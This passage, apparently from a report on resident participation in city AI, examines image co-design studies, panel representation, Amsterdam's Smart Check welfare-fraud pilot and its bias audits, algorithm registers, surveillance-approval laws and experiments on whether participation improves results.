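A neutral answer could mean that the resident thought both pictures were good, thought both were bad, or couldn't see a difference. Neutral answers were more common for inclusivity and diversity, which are hard to judge from a picture. They were also more common when a language model had written the prompt, possibly because its prompts were less specific and produced pictures that looked more alike. Many of the 1,100 answers therefore probably reflect the pictures more than residents' values.

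*The urban right to AI* treats neutral answers as a sign that a question needs public discussion rather than more tuning. This makes sense if residents are torn between two values, but not if they can't tell two plazas apart. A city could find out why residents answer neutrally by replacing the middle of the slider with three buttons labeled "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell".

Most participants favoured the tuned model at least slightly. Two who joined late, after the workshops that set the criteria, showed no clear preference. Two people are too few to prove anything, but the workshops may have taught the others to look for the same features. If so, residents who did not attend the workshops might see less improvement.

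### Whether a few residents can stand for a city

The researchers deliberately sought out groups that planners often overlook, so the 12 residents who rated streets were not a random sample of Montreal's roughly two million people. Even in a random sample of that size, if six people found a street welcoming, the true share in the city could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The interviews included only two people in the mobility-impaired group, so the citywide map for that group is based on the ratings of two people at most. Asking the same people for more ratings reveals a lot about their views but very little about anyone else's, even with almost 2,000 comparisons from each of 18 residents.

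A small group can still suit some tasks. One wheelchair user can establish that steps block an entrance, and a random sample of 12 people might not include any wheelchair users. The Montreal residents were well placed to suggest criteria and point out barriers, but there were too few of them to supply scores for a whole city.

Averages are also a poor summary when people disagree. In another exercise in the thesis, 17 participants ranked seven street pictures by inclusiveness, and their agreement was close to zero. In the rating exercise, group discussion narrowed the differences between people's scores but did not remove them. A city could keep the residents' criteria, ask a much larger random sample to rate the pictures, and publish the spread of ratings along with the average.

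### Pictures that persuade

A polished picture can make a rough idea look affordable and almost decided. One of six planning professionals interviewed for the WeDesign study warned that "an infinity of images can create expectations too high". The picture doesn't show the budgets and zoning rules that may prevent a design from being built.

The LIVS paper cites research in which AI-generated images of car-free American cities increased support for sustainable policies. Such images could help a city explain an unfamiliar plan, but they could also help it win support for a bad one, for example by showing new trees at a size they will take 30 years to reach. After the WeDesign workshop, Mushkani and colleagues recommended labelling each image as a concept, adding notes on feasibility and placing it beside an image of the street as it is now. A city could also add the estimated cost.

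### Which limits came from older models

Some of the problems in these studies are already out of date. Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model, had difficulty with French, which newer models handle much better. CoDesignAI's image model, from 2025, can change part of a photograph and keep the rest, which WeDesign's users had wanted. The Hamburg chatbot was probably repetitive partly because it used GPT-4, another 2023 model, and partly because of its fixed instructions. Newer image generators also follow detailed requests more closely, so they should put a ramp where a resident asks for one, though someone would still have to check that the real ramp wasn't too steep.

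The main arguments for these tools are that they work in more languages, reach more people and cost less, and better models also strengthen these arguments. The language argument is the most convincing, since a chatbot can answer in a language that nobody in the planning office speaks. The other two are plausible but largely untested. The Hamburg study recruited its participants, so it can't show whether a chatbot would attract people who normally ignore consultations. Zhang and colleagues warn that fees for commercial language models could become significant in large projects.

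### Comments that nobody has to answer

Improving the AI model doesn't oblige officials to act on what residents say. The WeDesign organisers told participants that the pictures were not binding. *AI-Enabled Participatory Urban Planning for Sustainable Smart Cities* (2026), a survey of 260 people in the Dammam area of Saudi Arabia, found relatively high awareness of AI but low perceived influence on planning. Only 14% of the respondents were residents, and the rest were mostly planners, officials and academics, so even people close to the process doubted that participation had much effect.

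Tang describes applying for a New York City identity card and phoning the 311 helpline with a question about it. The operator quickly brought in a Mandarin interpreter, but the system had no category for questions about the card. The operator could only forward the question as feedback, with a reply due in 14 business days, and the card arrived before the reply. Tang argues that cities should use AI to connect residents with the employee who can solve their problem. For a new square, that would mean naming the official who will answer comments, and the date of the reply, before asking residents to comment.

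## Representation, refusal and oversight

Naming the official who must answer comments gives residents someone to hold responsible. But a city also has to decide who can speak for residents, whether residents can refuse a system, and what they can do about it once it is running.

### Who speaks for residents

An open meeting is the simplest way to hear from residents. It costs little, and anyone can come, including people the organisers did not think to invite. But as Fung observed, it mostly attracts wealthier and better-educated residents.

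Random selection corrects much of the skew in who participates. A city might write to 10,000 random addresses, receive 400 acceptances, and draw a panel of 30 that matches the population by age, sex, district and education. But matching can't correct for differences the city doesn't measure. For example, the 4% who accept may trust the city more than the rest, which matters if the panel is discussing a fraud detection system.

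A random panel can also miss a small group altogether. Suppose 3% of residents have a particular disability. Each seat has a 97% chance of going to someone without it, so the chance that all 30 seats do is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%:

| Panel members with the disability | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 17% |
| Three or more | 6% |

The panel has a 77% chance of including at most one such person, who may find it hard to contradict 29 others. It would need 99 members for a 95% chance of including at least one. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam are in a similar position. They numbered about 35,000 at the end of 2024, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), or just under 4% of the city's population. A random panel of 30 would have roughly a one-in-three chance of including none.

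Reserving seats for the people most affected solves that problem but makes the panel a poor guide to public opinion. Suppose a city sets aside six of the 30 seats for a group that makes up 3% of the population. If 80% of the group and 40% of everyone else oppose a system, about 41% of the city opposes it, but on average 48% of the panel will. The city should report the two groups' votes separately, which would also show councillors that the people most affected were twice as likely to oppose the system.

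Somebody also has to choose who fills the reserved seats. Bus passengers and welfare applicants seldom elect representatives. Advocates know the rules and can make time for meetings, but they may disagree with the people they speak for.

*Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes an attempt in Amsterdam to consult residents broadly while including vulnerable groups. The researchers collected 331 complete responses to an online survey about data and AI, and held workshops with 30 people from groups they considered vulnerable, mainly older residents and representatives of youth organisations. Between 94% and 96% of respondents accepted air quality sensors in public spaces, while most rejected facial recognition in residential areas. The discussions also produced "red lines", including any use of biometric data and predictive systems for law enforcement.

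A group that makes up 3% of the city would supply only about ten of 331 survey responses, so adding the workshops was sensible. But the organisers decided which groups counted as vulnerable, and a different choice might have produced different red lines.

Random selection suits questions in which the whole city has a similar stake, such as how to weigh average bus waits against the longest ones. When a system could seriously harm a small group, it is better to reserve seats for members of that group.

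### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam consulted a committee of the second kind about Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Welfare is unlike urban services such as transport and waste collection, but few city algorithms have such an open record. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city gave journalists the model and extensive documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing data on real applicants, so officials ran the journalists' tests on that data themselves and sent back the totals.

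In the existing process, a caseworker reviews every application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit a home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and the applicant's payments may be late in the meantime. City officials started designing Smart Check in 2019 to reduce investigations while finding more real errors. They projected it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

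They also knew the risks. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score. The developers chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so that staff could see what had raised a score. They left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. But if investigators had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the training data would still contain those mistakes.

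### The Participation Council's objection

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and advocates. In response to the council's feedback, the developers used fewer factors and excluded some that could introduce bias, including age. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued", and it took no further part.

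The council also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, for every 1,000 applicants, the city would score 970 honest people for possible fraud to find 30 dishonest ones. Officials could reply that caseworkers already checked all 1,000, so the model would replace existing checks. The disagreement was partly about whether it is worse to be screened by a computer than by a caseworker. Henk Kroon, who assists benefit recipients, thought it was, because officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls".

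The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead.

### A correction that did not last

Officials defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups. Suppose 500 men and 500 women submit applications with nothing wrong in them. If the model flags 57 of the men and 50 of the women, it is 14% more likely to flag an innocent man than an innocent woman.

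Analysts tested the first version of Smart Check in May 2022 and found a gap of exactly that size between men and women. This version was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. For example, suppose investigators had found errors in 60 of 100 applications from non-Western nationals and 40 of 100 from Western nationals. Counting each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25 gives both groups 50 errors. The developers would also adjust the weights of the error-free applications so that their totals are equal. This gives the model less basis for treating anything associated with nationality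 as a warning sign.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that fair results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain areas.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more applications than before, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing which to flag. Its bias had reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

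Some of this reversal could have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the true rate of wrongful flags was 10% for both sexes, random variation could easily produce a gap of up to three percentage points. Smaller groups are even harder to check. Five yes-or-no characteristics would divide the 1,600 applicants into 32 groups, with an average of only 50 people in each.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination and wanted about another year of testing. More data would have helped settle the question, but collecting it would have risked more wrongful investigations.

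### How the city explained its decision

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but cautioned that the figure was uncertain because its own staff had done much of the work.

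Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said it had perhaps been unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated uses of AI. He ruled out using it to evaluate welfare applicants again.

Stopping the pilot returned all decisions to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uncomfortable with this. The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

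### What the objection changed

The Participation Council changed the model but not the decision to test it. Elected councillors had even less influence, because officials told them about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, said the city council was "being informed" and not asked to vote.

The objection may have helped to end the project, but there is no direct evidence of this. Groot Wassink's main reason for ending it was the pilot's results. He also expected political criticism, which a written objection from benefit recipients would have strengthened. The council had objected to the experiment itself, and even a fair and accurate Smart Check would not have resolved its concerns about rights and proportionality. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued without the council's agreement.

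The results supported the council's fear of discrimination. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. She added that the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. De Koning thought the members felt too strongly about the benefits system ever to have supported the project. He may have been right, but the members had good reason to be upset and could still have been right about the risks.

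The council's influence was also limited because it joined two years after the design began. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such ideas would have been easier to consider in 2019, before years of work had gone into fraud detection.

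Goelzer's (2024) short account in *Slimme Check* credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use but leaves out its objection. The council did provide input, but a reader would reasonably assume that it also supported the project, so omitting its refusal comes close to participation-washing.

### Who should be able to say no

Individuals can refuse some systems, such as an app that asks for their location. But every application would go through Smart Check, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public description of the system. People who can't pay their rent are unlikely to withdraw an application in protest. A single driver can't opt out of an adaptive traffic signal either, so refusal in such cases has to be collective.

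A city could give a body like the Participation Council a veto. Its members know what a wrongful investigation is like, and a veto would force officials to take their objections seriously. But 15 unelected people would then be deciding for about 35,000 recipients, as well as for future applicants and taxpayers. And if Smart Check had worked as its designers hoped, a veto would have left more innocent people under investigation.

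It would be better if an objection forced elected councillors to hold a public vote, and give written reasons, before the project could continue. In Amsterdam, that vote would have taken place in spring 2022, about a year before the pilot. Councillors might still have approved Smart Check, but they would have had to explain why they disagreed with the advisory council.

Residents and officials could also agree in advance on the results that would end a pilot. Amsterdam did part of this by monitoring bias and performance, and it deserves credit for stopping when the model failed on both. For example, they might agree to end a pilot if the model flags more people than caseworkers do, or if its rate of wrongful flags differs between men and women by more than five percentage points. With 1,600 applications, a limit of one point would be too strict, because chance alone could produce a larger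 difference.

### Public votes on surveillance technology

Some US cities and counties require elected representatives to vote before a department can use surveillance technology. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first of these laws in 2016, and more than 20 local governments have followed. Typically, a department publishes a proposed policy and a report on the technology's cost and its effects on civil liberties. The council then hears from the public and votes, and the department reports each year on how it has used the technology. In Oakland, a commission of residents reviews proposals first and advises the council.

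Laws that require a vote before a city adopts surveillance technology bind city departments, so they are much stronger than an advisory committee's letter. Councillors usually hold this vote at a public meeting, but San Francisco has also put surveillance rules to a referendum. Its 2019 law banned city departments from using facial recognition and required the city's elected board to approve other surveillance technology. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before they have to seek approval. Given that result, privacy campaigners can't assume that residents will refuse a system when they get the chance.

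Such a law is also limited in what it covers. Cameras like those on Dallas's waste trucks could fall under it, depending on how it defines surveillance. A model that only reads application forms might not, and a program that plans bus timetables almost certainly wouldn't.

### Contracts that allow audit and withdrawal

A contract can give a city powers that no general law provides. CIDOB (2025) mentions an AI procurement policy at Toronto's police department and notes that cities also use guidelines and bans. *The urban right to AI* proposes "sunset" clauses, which end a system's authorisation unless the city renews it, and clauses that guarantee access for auditors.

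Amsterdam's arrangement with the journalists could be a model for an audit clause. The supplier would have to run an independent auditor's tests on real data and return only the totals, so the auditor would never see anyone's personal records. Without this clause, a supplier could refuse the tests on grounds of privacy or commercial secrecy.

A withdrawal clause matters because refusing a system becomes more expensive after a city has signed a contract. Suppose a city signs a three-year contract for $2.4 million, paid in equal monthly instalments, and discovers a serious bias in the system after six months. Without a right to withdraw, it may still owe $2 million. The clause could let the city leave without penalty if the system exceeds an agreed error limit for three months in a row.

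These terms bind the city and the supplier, but residents aren't parties to the contract and usually can't enforce it. An audit clause is of little use unless somebody pays for the audit. The free and cheap tools that Johnson and colleagues described may come with the supplier's standard terms, which no one at the city has negotiated.

### Algorithm registers

Residents can't object to an AI system they have never heard of, so Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first public AI registers in 2020. According to Calvium, a digital design company, residents could use the registers to find out why the city used a system, whom it affected, what data it needed and how the city prevented discrimination. They could also send feedback.

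Helsinki's register currently includes a parking chatbot and a library assistant, and names the officials responsible for overseeing each system, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026). In October 2026 the city published guidance that services must tell customers whenever AI affects the service they receive or the handling of their case. Such a notice reaches people when they need it, including those who would not look in the register.

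Smart Check's entry shows that a register can be misleading. The city last updated the entry in September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot. It lists the system as out of use, but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer to almost all groups. The pilot's results contradicted this description, and the entry omits them. A city official considering a similar system could read the entry and conclude that the method worked.

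Officials also submitted the entry late, in spring 2023, when the model was ready for testing. The entry could therefore inform residents about the pilot but not help them influence the design. An entry submitted at the start of a project, then updated with results and the reasons for stopping, would be more useful.

Neither Amsterdam nor Helsinki appears to have published how many residents use its register or what the city changed because of their feedback. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* distinguishes nominal transparency, where an organisation only releases information, from effective transparency, where people can understand the information and use it. On the available evidence, the registers provide nominal transparency, but it is unclear how often residents can understand and use the information in them.

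Registers can be useful even if few people use them, because one journalist or lawyer who reads an entry can alert thousands of people. But in Smart Check's case, the most detailed scrutiny came through a public records request, which produced the code and documents that the register lacked. A city could learn more about how people use its register by printing a link to the relevant entry on every decision letter, then publishing the number of visits, the questions people asked and the changes it made.

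### Complaints and appeals

A complaint route works only if people can tell that something has gone wrong. In March 2024 The Markup, a news outlet, found that New York's chatbot for businesses was wrongly telling users they could keep employees' tips and refuse cash. The city pointed to its disclaimers, but MoveTheNeedle.news notes that users could spot the errors only if they already knew the answers they were asking for.

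Appeals have a similar gap because they usually concern a final decision. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged an applicant and investigators had then approved the claim, the applicant would have had no refusal to appeal, even if the money had arrived weeks late. To close this gap, the city would need to tell applicants that a model had flagged them and let them challenge the flag.

European law gives residents some binding protection. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means that seriously affect a person. Amsterdam designed Smart Check so that employees would make every decision, which would have made that protection harder to invoke. The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither law gives residents a vote on whether their city should use a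 system.

Complaints are likely to be as uneven here as complaints about bins, so a city should also check a random sample of cases, including those of people the system did not select.

### A proposed right to AI

*The urban right to AI* would replace this patchwork with a set of entitlements. It extends an older idea, the "right to the city", which holds that the people who live in a city should shape it. Its six minimum entitlements are:

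- disclosure and notice that a system is in use
- participation that carries real power
- documents that people can understand
- ways to contest decisions and get a remedy
- data practices that don't exploit the people who supply the data
- representation of different groups' views, without merging them into one

The proposal also includes outright prohibitions, and permanent deliberative groups to oversee systems and refer disputes to higher authorities.

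Smart Check met some of these standards well. The city published a description of the system, chose an explainable model and opened its records to outsiders. Smart Check failed mainly on participation with real power, because the Participation Council could suggest changes but not stop the pilot. This suggests that a city can be transparent while giving residents little control.

If participation were a right, residents would no longer depend on officials' goodwill to take part. But it is hard to decide what the right would entitle them to when they disagree. If benefit recipients oppose a system and most other residents support it, both groups could invoke the right. Elected councillors could settle the dispute by vote, but recipients might lose, so the right would have to include some protection that a majority can't remove, which the outright prohibitions could provide.

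The right to AI is an academic proposal and is not legally binding. A city could make parts of it binding through a local law or its contracts.

### The UN toolbox

On 4 November 2026, United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), a UN initiative, launched a more practical guide, the Toolbox for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era. The ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, led the work with UN-Habitat. The ITU says the first release contains guiding principles, an eight-step implementation cycle, risk-based safeguards, measurement tools and templates.

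*New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (Gibson, 2026) lists the toolbox's four core rules. A city should identify the problem it wants to solve before it considers any technology, make sure that people keep real control of public decisions, add safeguards when a system could have a larger impact, and accept that deciding against AI can be the responsible choice.

The third rule calls for stronger safeguards where the risks are greater, as MoveTheNeedle.news explains. Routine tasks such as transcription need only light safeguards. For systems that affect legal rights, safety or essential services, the toolbox recommends that a city assess the effects on human rights, get an independent review and make it mandatory to consult the people affected.

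Amsterdam had used all of the recommended protections, at least in some form, before it piloted Smart Check. It assessed the system's effects on human rights, had outside bodies review it and consulted benefit recipients. A city could therefore use these protections and still override the people it consulted. The rule about not using AI would have helped more, but only if someone other than the project's managers could invoke it.

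The toolbox is voluntary, so even its "mandatory" consultation applies only where a city chooses to adopt it. UN-Habitat's *International guidelines on people centred smart cities* (2025) are also non-binding. Voluntary guidance may still be useful to cities that have no rules of their own. According to the same document, only 36% of cities have adopted ethical guidelines for AI and 20% have data protection regulations.

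The first pilot cities are Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad, and U4SSC's *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities* invites others to put the guidance into practice in 2027. Dubai has no elected city council, so residents there could not rely on councillors to vote on an objection. Each pilot city could publish a list of the systems it considered and rejected, and who objected to them. U4SSC is accepting feedback until 31 March 2027, so cities and residents' groups can still ask that the next release specify who has the power to refuse a system.

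## Whether participation changes results

Cities often justify participation by its results, which could mean how well the system works, who gains from it, whether people accept it, or what the participants learn. A project can do well on one of these and badly on another. Apart from these results, a right to refuse a system can be worth having even if residents never improve one.

Suppose residents of the invented city persuade the council to switch the spare truck from the efficient round to the even one. Their participation has made the service slightly less effective but much more equal. A survey might then find that most households consider the new round fair, or that hardly any have noticed it. Workshop participants may also have learned how a forecasting model works, though this does not improve bin collection.

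Acceptance and learning are the easiest outcomes to measure, because an organiser can hand out a questionnaire at the end of a workshop. Measuring the other two outcomes takes months of inspections in districts that took part and districts that didn't. Most of the evidence is therefore about what people think of AI systems, and very little is about whether residents' participation improves them.

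### Why success stories prove little

Cities decide for themselves whether to use co-design. Those that do may have more money, more capable staff and officials who already listen to complaints, and such cities would tend to run better services even without it.

Suppose 100 cities introduce the same bin model. Half of the cities are well run, and 80% of their projects succeed. The other half are badly run, and 40% of theirs succeed. Co-design makes no difference in either group, but 40 of the well-run cities choose it and only ten of the badly run ones do:

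| | Well-run cities | Badly run cities | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-design | 40 | 10 | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Ordinary design | 10 | 40 | 24 of 50 (48%) |

Co-design seems to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points, even though it had no effect, because of selection bias: the cities that chose it were already more likely to succeed. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing cities with similar budgets and staff, but they can't easily measure whether a mayor listens.

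Unreported failures make the problem worse. If the cities report 27 of the 36 co-design successes but only two of the 14 failures, a reader will find 29 projects with a success rate of 93%. Amsterdam's Smart Check is an exception, since openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* mentions both the advisory council's input and the end of the project.

Evidence from real projects has similar weaknesses. Smell Pittsburgh's researchers surveyed people who were mostly campaigning already, the published summary of URBANAGE and drOp lists no feature that changed, and WeBuildAI involved a single charity that was willing to share its decisions. Randomly assigning which places get co-design would remove the selection bias.

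### Two choice experiments in Germany

In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) ran two randomized experiments with more than 3,000 people in Germany to study how much people value involvement. They used conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people choose between whole products that differ in several features at once. Researchers use it because people tend to call every good feature important when asked about each one separately.

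The first experiment, for which the researchers recruited about 600 people, concerned algorithms that help police predict burglaries. Each respondent saw ten pairs of algorithms and, for each pair, chose one of the two or said that they would prefer no algorithm. The algorithms differed in four ways:

| Feature | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | None; stakeholders give their opinions; the developers ask stakeholders for their consent |
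| Transparency | Only the software company understands the algorithm; the police department understands it in general terms; independent experts test it |
| Effectiveness | The algorithm predicts 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries |
| Cost | €6, €12 or €18 per household per year |

The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature added to an algorithm's appeal. Each extra burglary predicted per 100 added about 0.15 points. Transparency to the police department added about 0.68 points, the same as predicting 4.5 extra burglaries per 100.

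The formula used for the food charity's pairwise comparisons also converts these values into choices. Suppose algorithm A predicts 10 burglaries in 100 and the police understand it, while algorithm B predicts 15 and only the company understands it. The five extra burglaries B predicts are worth 0.75 points, which slightly outweighs the preference for an algorithm the police understand and puts B ahead by about 0.07. Among people who choose one of the two, about 52% would pick B.

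The second experiment recruited 2,661 people and added an algorithm for predicting skin cancer. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of the two subjects, and to algorithms that detected either 5% to 15% of cases or 85% to 95%. Respondents valued transparency as much as about four percentage points of effectiveness in the low range and more than six in the high range. Involvement also made an algorithm more attractive, but less so than transparency.

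It made no difference to respondents whether stakeholders gave opinions or the developers asked for their consent. Arnstein would have put those arrangements on different rungs of her ladder, but respondents seem to have cared only that there was some involvement. König and colleagues concluded that people readily give up involvement for small gains in effectiveness and are unlikely to demand accountable algorithms. They argued that governments therefore need firm rules on accountability, because public pressure won't produce it.

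### What the choices can't show

The gains were not that small. Predicting 9 burglaries in 100 instead of 5 is an 80% increase. For skin cancer, raising detection from 85% to 91% cuts missed cases from 15 in 100 to 9. Many supporters of participation would accept less involvement in return for gains like these.

The estimates also depend on what the researchers showed respondents. People who saw algorithms that detected 5% to 15% of cases were no more likely to reject them than people who saw algorithms that detected 85% to 95%. They seem to have compared the options with one another rather than with a standard of their own. Telling some respondents that human experts predicted only 2.1% of burglaries made no difference either.

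The researchers defined effectiveness as recall, the share of burglaries an algorithm predicted, and left out false alarms to keep the choice simple. An algorithm that marked every street as a likely target would predict all 100 burglaries but be useless to the police. Respondents were therefore weighing citizen involvement against a score that can rise while a system gets worse for the people it wrongly flags.

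Respondents also had little personal reason to want a say. The question was about "stakeholders", who might be other people, and nothing in the experiment had harmed anyone. König and colleagues acknowledge that people may care more about accountability when an algorithm has treated them badly. Their sample is closer to the population of Amsterdam than to the benefit recipients whom Smart Check would have scored.

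The main limitation of the experiments is that they treat involvement and effectiveness as separate features, while the best practical argument for participation is that involvement makes projects more effective. If residents tell the city about the street market and the truck then prevents more overflows, even someone who cares only about overflows should want residents involved. A patient may prefer an accurate diagnosis to a doctor who listens, but this doesn't show that doctors who listen make worse diagnoses. Stated preferences can measure how much effectiveness people would give up for involvement, but not whether involvement actually reduces effectiveness.

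Other studies give a different impression of what the public wants. In a conjoint experiment in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people generally preferred public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies, and safety to innovation. This is compatible with the German results, since someone can want the government to supervise AI without wanting to attend a workshop about it. A public dialogue commissioned in October 2025 by ai@cam, an AI programme at the University of Cambridge, is harder to reconcile with the German results. The interim findings in *Public dialogue on AI in local government* describe residents as "willing partners", but only if councils involve them in developing AI. People may insist less on this condition when they have to give something up for it, so the dialogue is better evidence that residents like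 the idea of being involved than of how much they value it.

### A good result against a good procedure

An experiment in the United States let people experience a decision before they judged it. For *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers read about an algorithm that would decide who received a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The algorithm didn't exist, and the researchers told each worker at random that they had passed or failed.

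The researchers also varied how they described the algorithm. Some workers saw similar error rates for different groups, while others saw far more errors for women than for men. The descriptions also differed in who had built the algorithm, how much the organisation published about it, whether it used machine learning or rules written by experts, and whether staff reviewed its decisions.

The 579 workers whose answers counted rated the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale. Those who had failed rated it 1.04 points lower than those who had passed. Bias against groups lowered the rating by 0.41 points. The development procedures had no significant effect on their own, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

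These arrangements did matter when the algorithm was biased. With an outside supplier, little published information, expert rules and no staff review, bias lowered the rating by about 1.1 points. With an in-house team and everything else the same, it lowered the rating by only about 0.1. Publishing more about the algorithm made people react more strongly to bias, which is useful to a city that wants residents to notice a biased system. The result for outside suppliers is relevant to the many cities that buy their AI.

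None of the design teams in Wang and colleagues' experiment included the workers themselves. The mixed team consisted of computer scientists and other staff, so the study can't show what happens when affected people help to design an algorithm. However, it shows that people's own results can distort a survey about fairness. If a co-designed truck round improves the service for 60% of households and an ordinary round improves it for 40%, the co-designed one will probably get higher ratings even if nobody cares how the city designed it. If co-design made the service worse for most households, they might give it low ratings even if they valued the process.

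### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have varied what people know about an AI system, or the institution that runs it, but none of those below compared residents who helped design the system with residents who did not.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a British survey experiment that described human or AI-run services for tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Describing AI's efficiency gains raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the description mentioned that decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge. Participation might restore some of that control, which a fourth version of the description could test. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 4,200 people about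 AI in policing that varied the institutional setting but not the public's role.

Reassuring people about AI seems to achieve little. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI hardly changed people's trust in government projects or their support for them. Their existing trust in government and worries about privacy were better predictors of both. In another study in the review, fuller explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. Telling residents in a leaflet that a system was "co-designed" would probably have just as little effect.

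Questionnaires may also miss things that people value. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026) found no significant effects in its statistical analysis of how people judged different combinations of human and AI decision-making. But in interviews, people said they wanted meaningful human involvement, with a chance to explain their circumstances before a decision and to discuss an appeal afterwards. Many residents may want this say in their own case more than a say in the system's design.

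The closest experiment to participation tested how people respond to decisions they disagree with. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that asks people about their experiences of a policy issue, and a display that shows those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 people each saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who explored the display considered the decisions more legitimate, and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. If this holds for real decisions, a family in Boston might have accepted an unwelcome school start time more easily after hearing from a family that gained sleep. But the decisions in the experiment did not affect participants' lives, whereas Boston's parents stood to lose their childcare.

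### What smart-city participants learn

*Evaluating the Impact of Public Participation Processes on Participants* (Senior, Temeljotov Salaj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ten years of research on how to evaluate participation in smart cities. Most of the processes studied only informed or consulted people, often online. Few papers covered cases where residents set the agenda or shared management.

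The review sorted the effects that researchers had looked for into six types:

| Type of effect on participants | Studies |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, skills and learning | 7 |
| Awareness of the issue | 6 |
| Satisfaction | 6 |
| Changed behaviour | 4 |
| Willingness to take part again | 4 |
| Attitudes | 4 |

The numbers overlap because some studies appear under several headings. They count the studies that used each measure, so they don't show how large the effects were. Two of the entries under changed behaviour record how likely people said they were to change, and people don't always follow through.

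Senior and colleagues' scoping review maps the field without assessing the quality of the studies, as is common for such reviews. It also excludes project reports, where a city might have recorded a failure. The review is reasonable support for the view that participants often learn something, but it can't show whether their knowledge reached the developers. A workshop might teach a resident what a false alarm is without teaching the developers about the street market.

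### Village votes in Indonesia

Better evidence on what participation changes comes from public works without AI. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports a field experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. The villages were choosing projects such as roads, bridges and wells under a national programme funded through a World Bank loan. Each village proposed two projects, one from the whole village and one from the women only.

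Representatives normally chose the projects at meetings. In an average village of 2,200 people, about 48 attended, many of them officials or neighbourhood leaders. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to vote on the projects instead, while 32 kept the meetings. On average, 807 people voted, or 79% of those eligible. In both groups, the list of possible projects came from smaller meetings in each hamlet.

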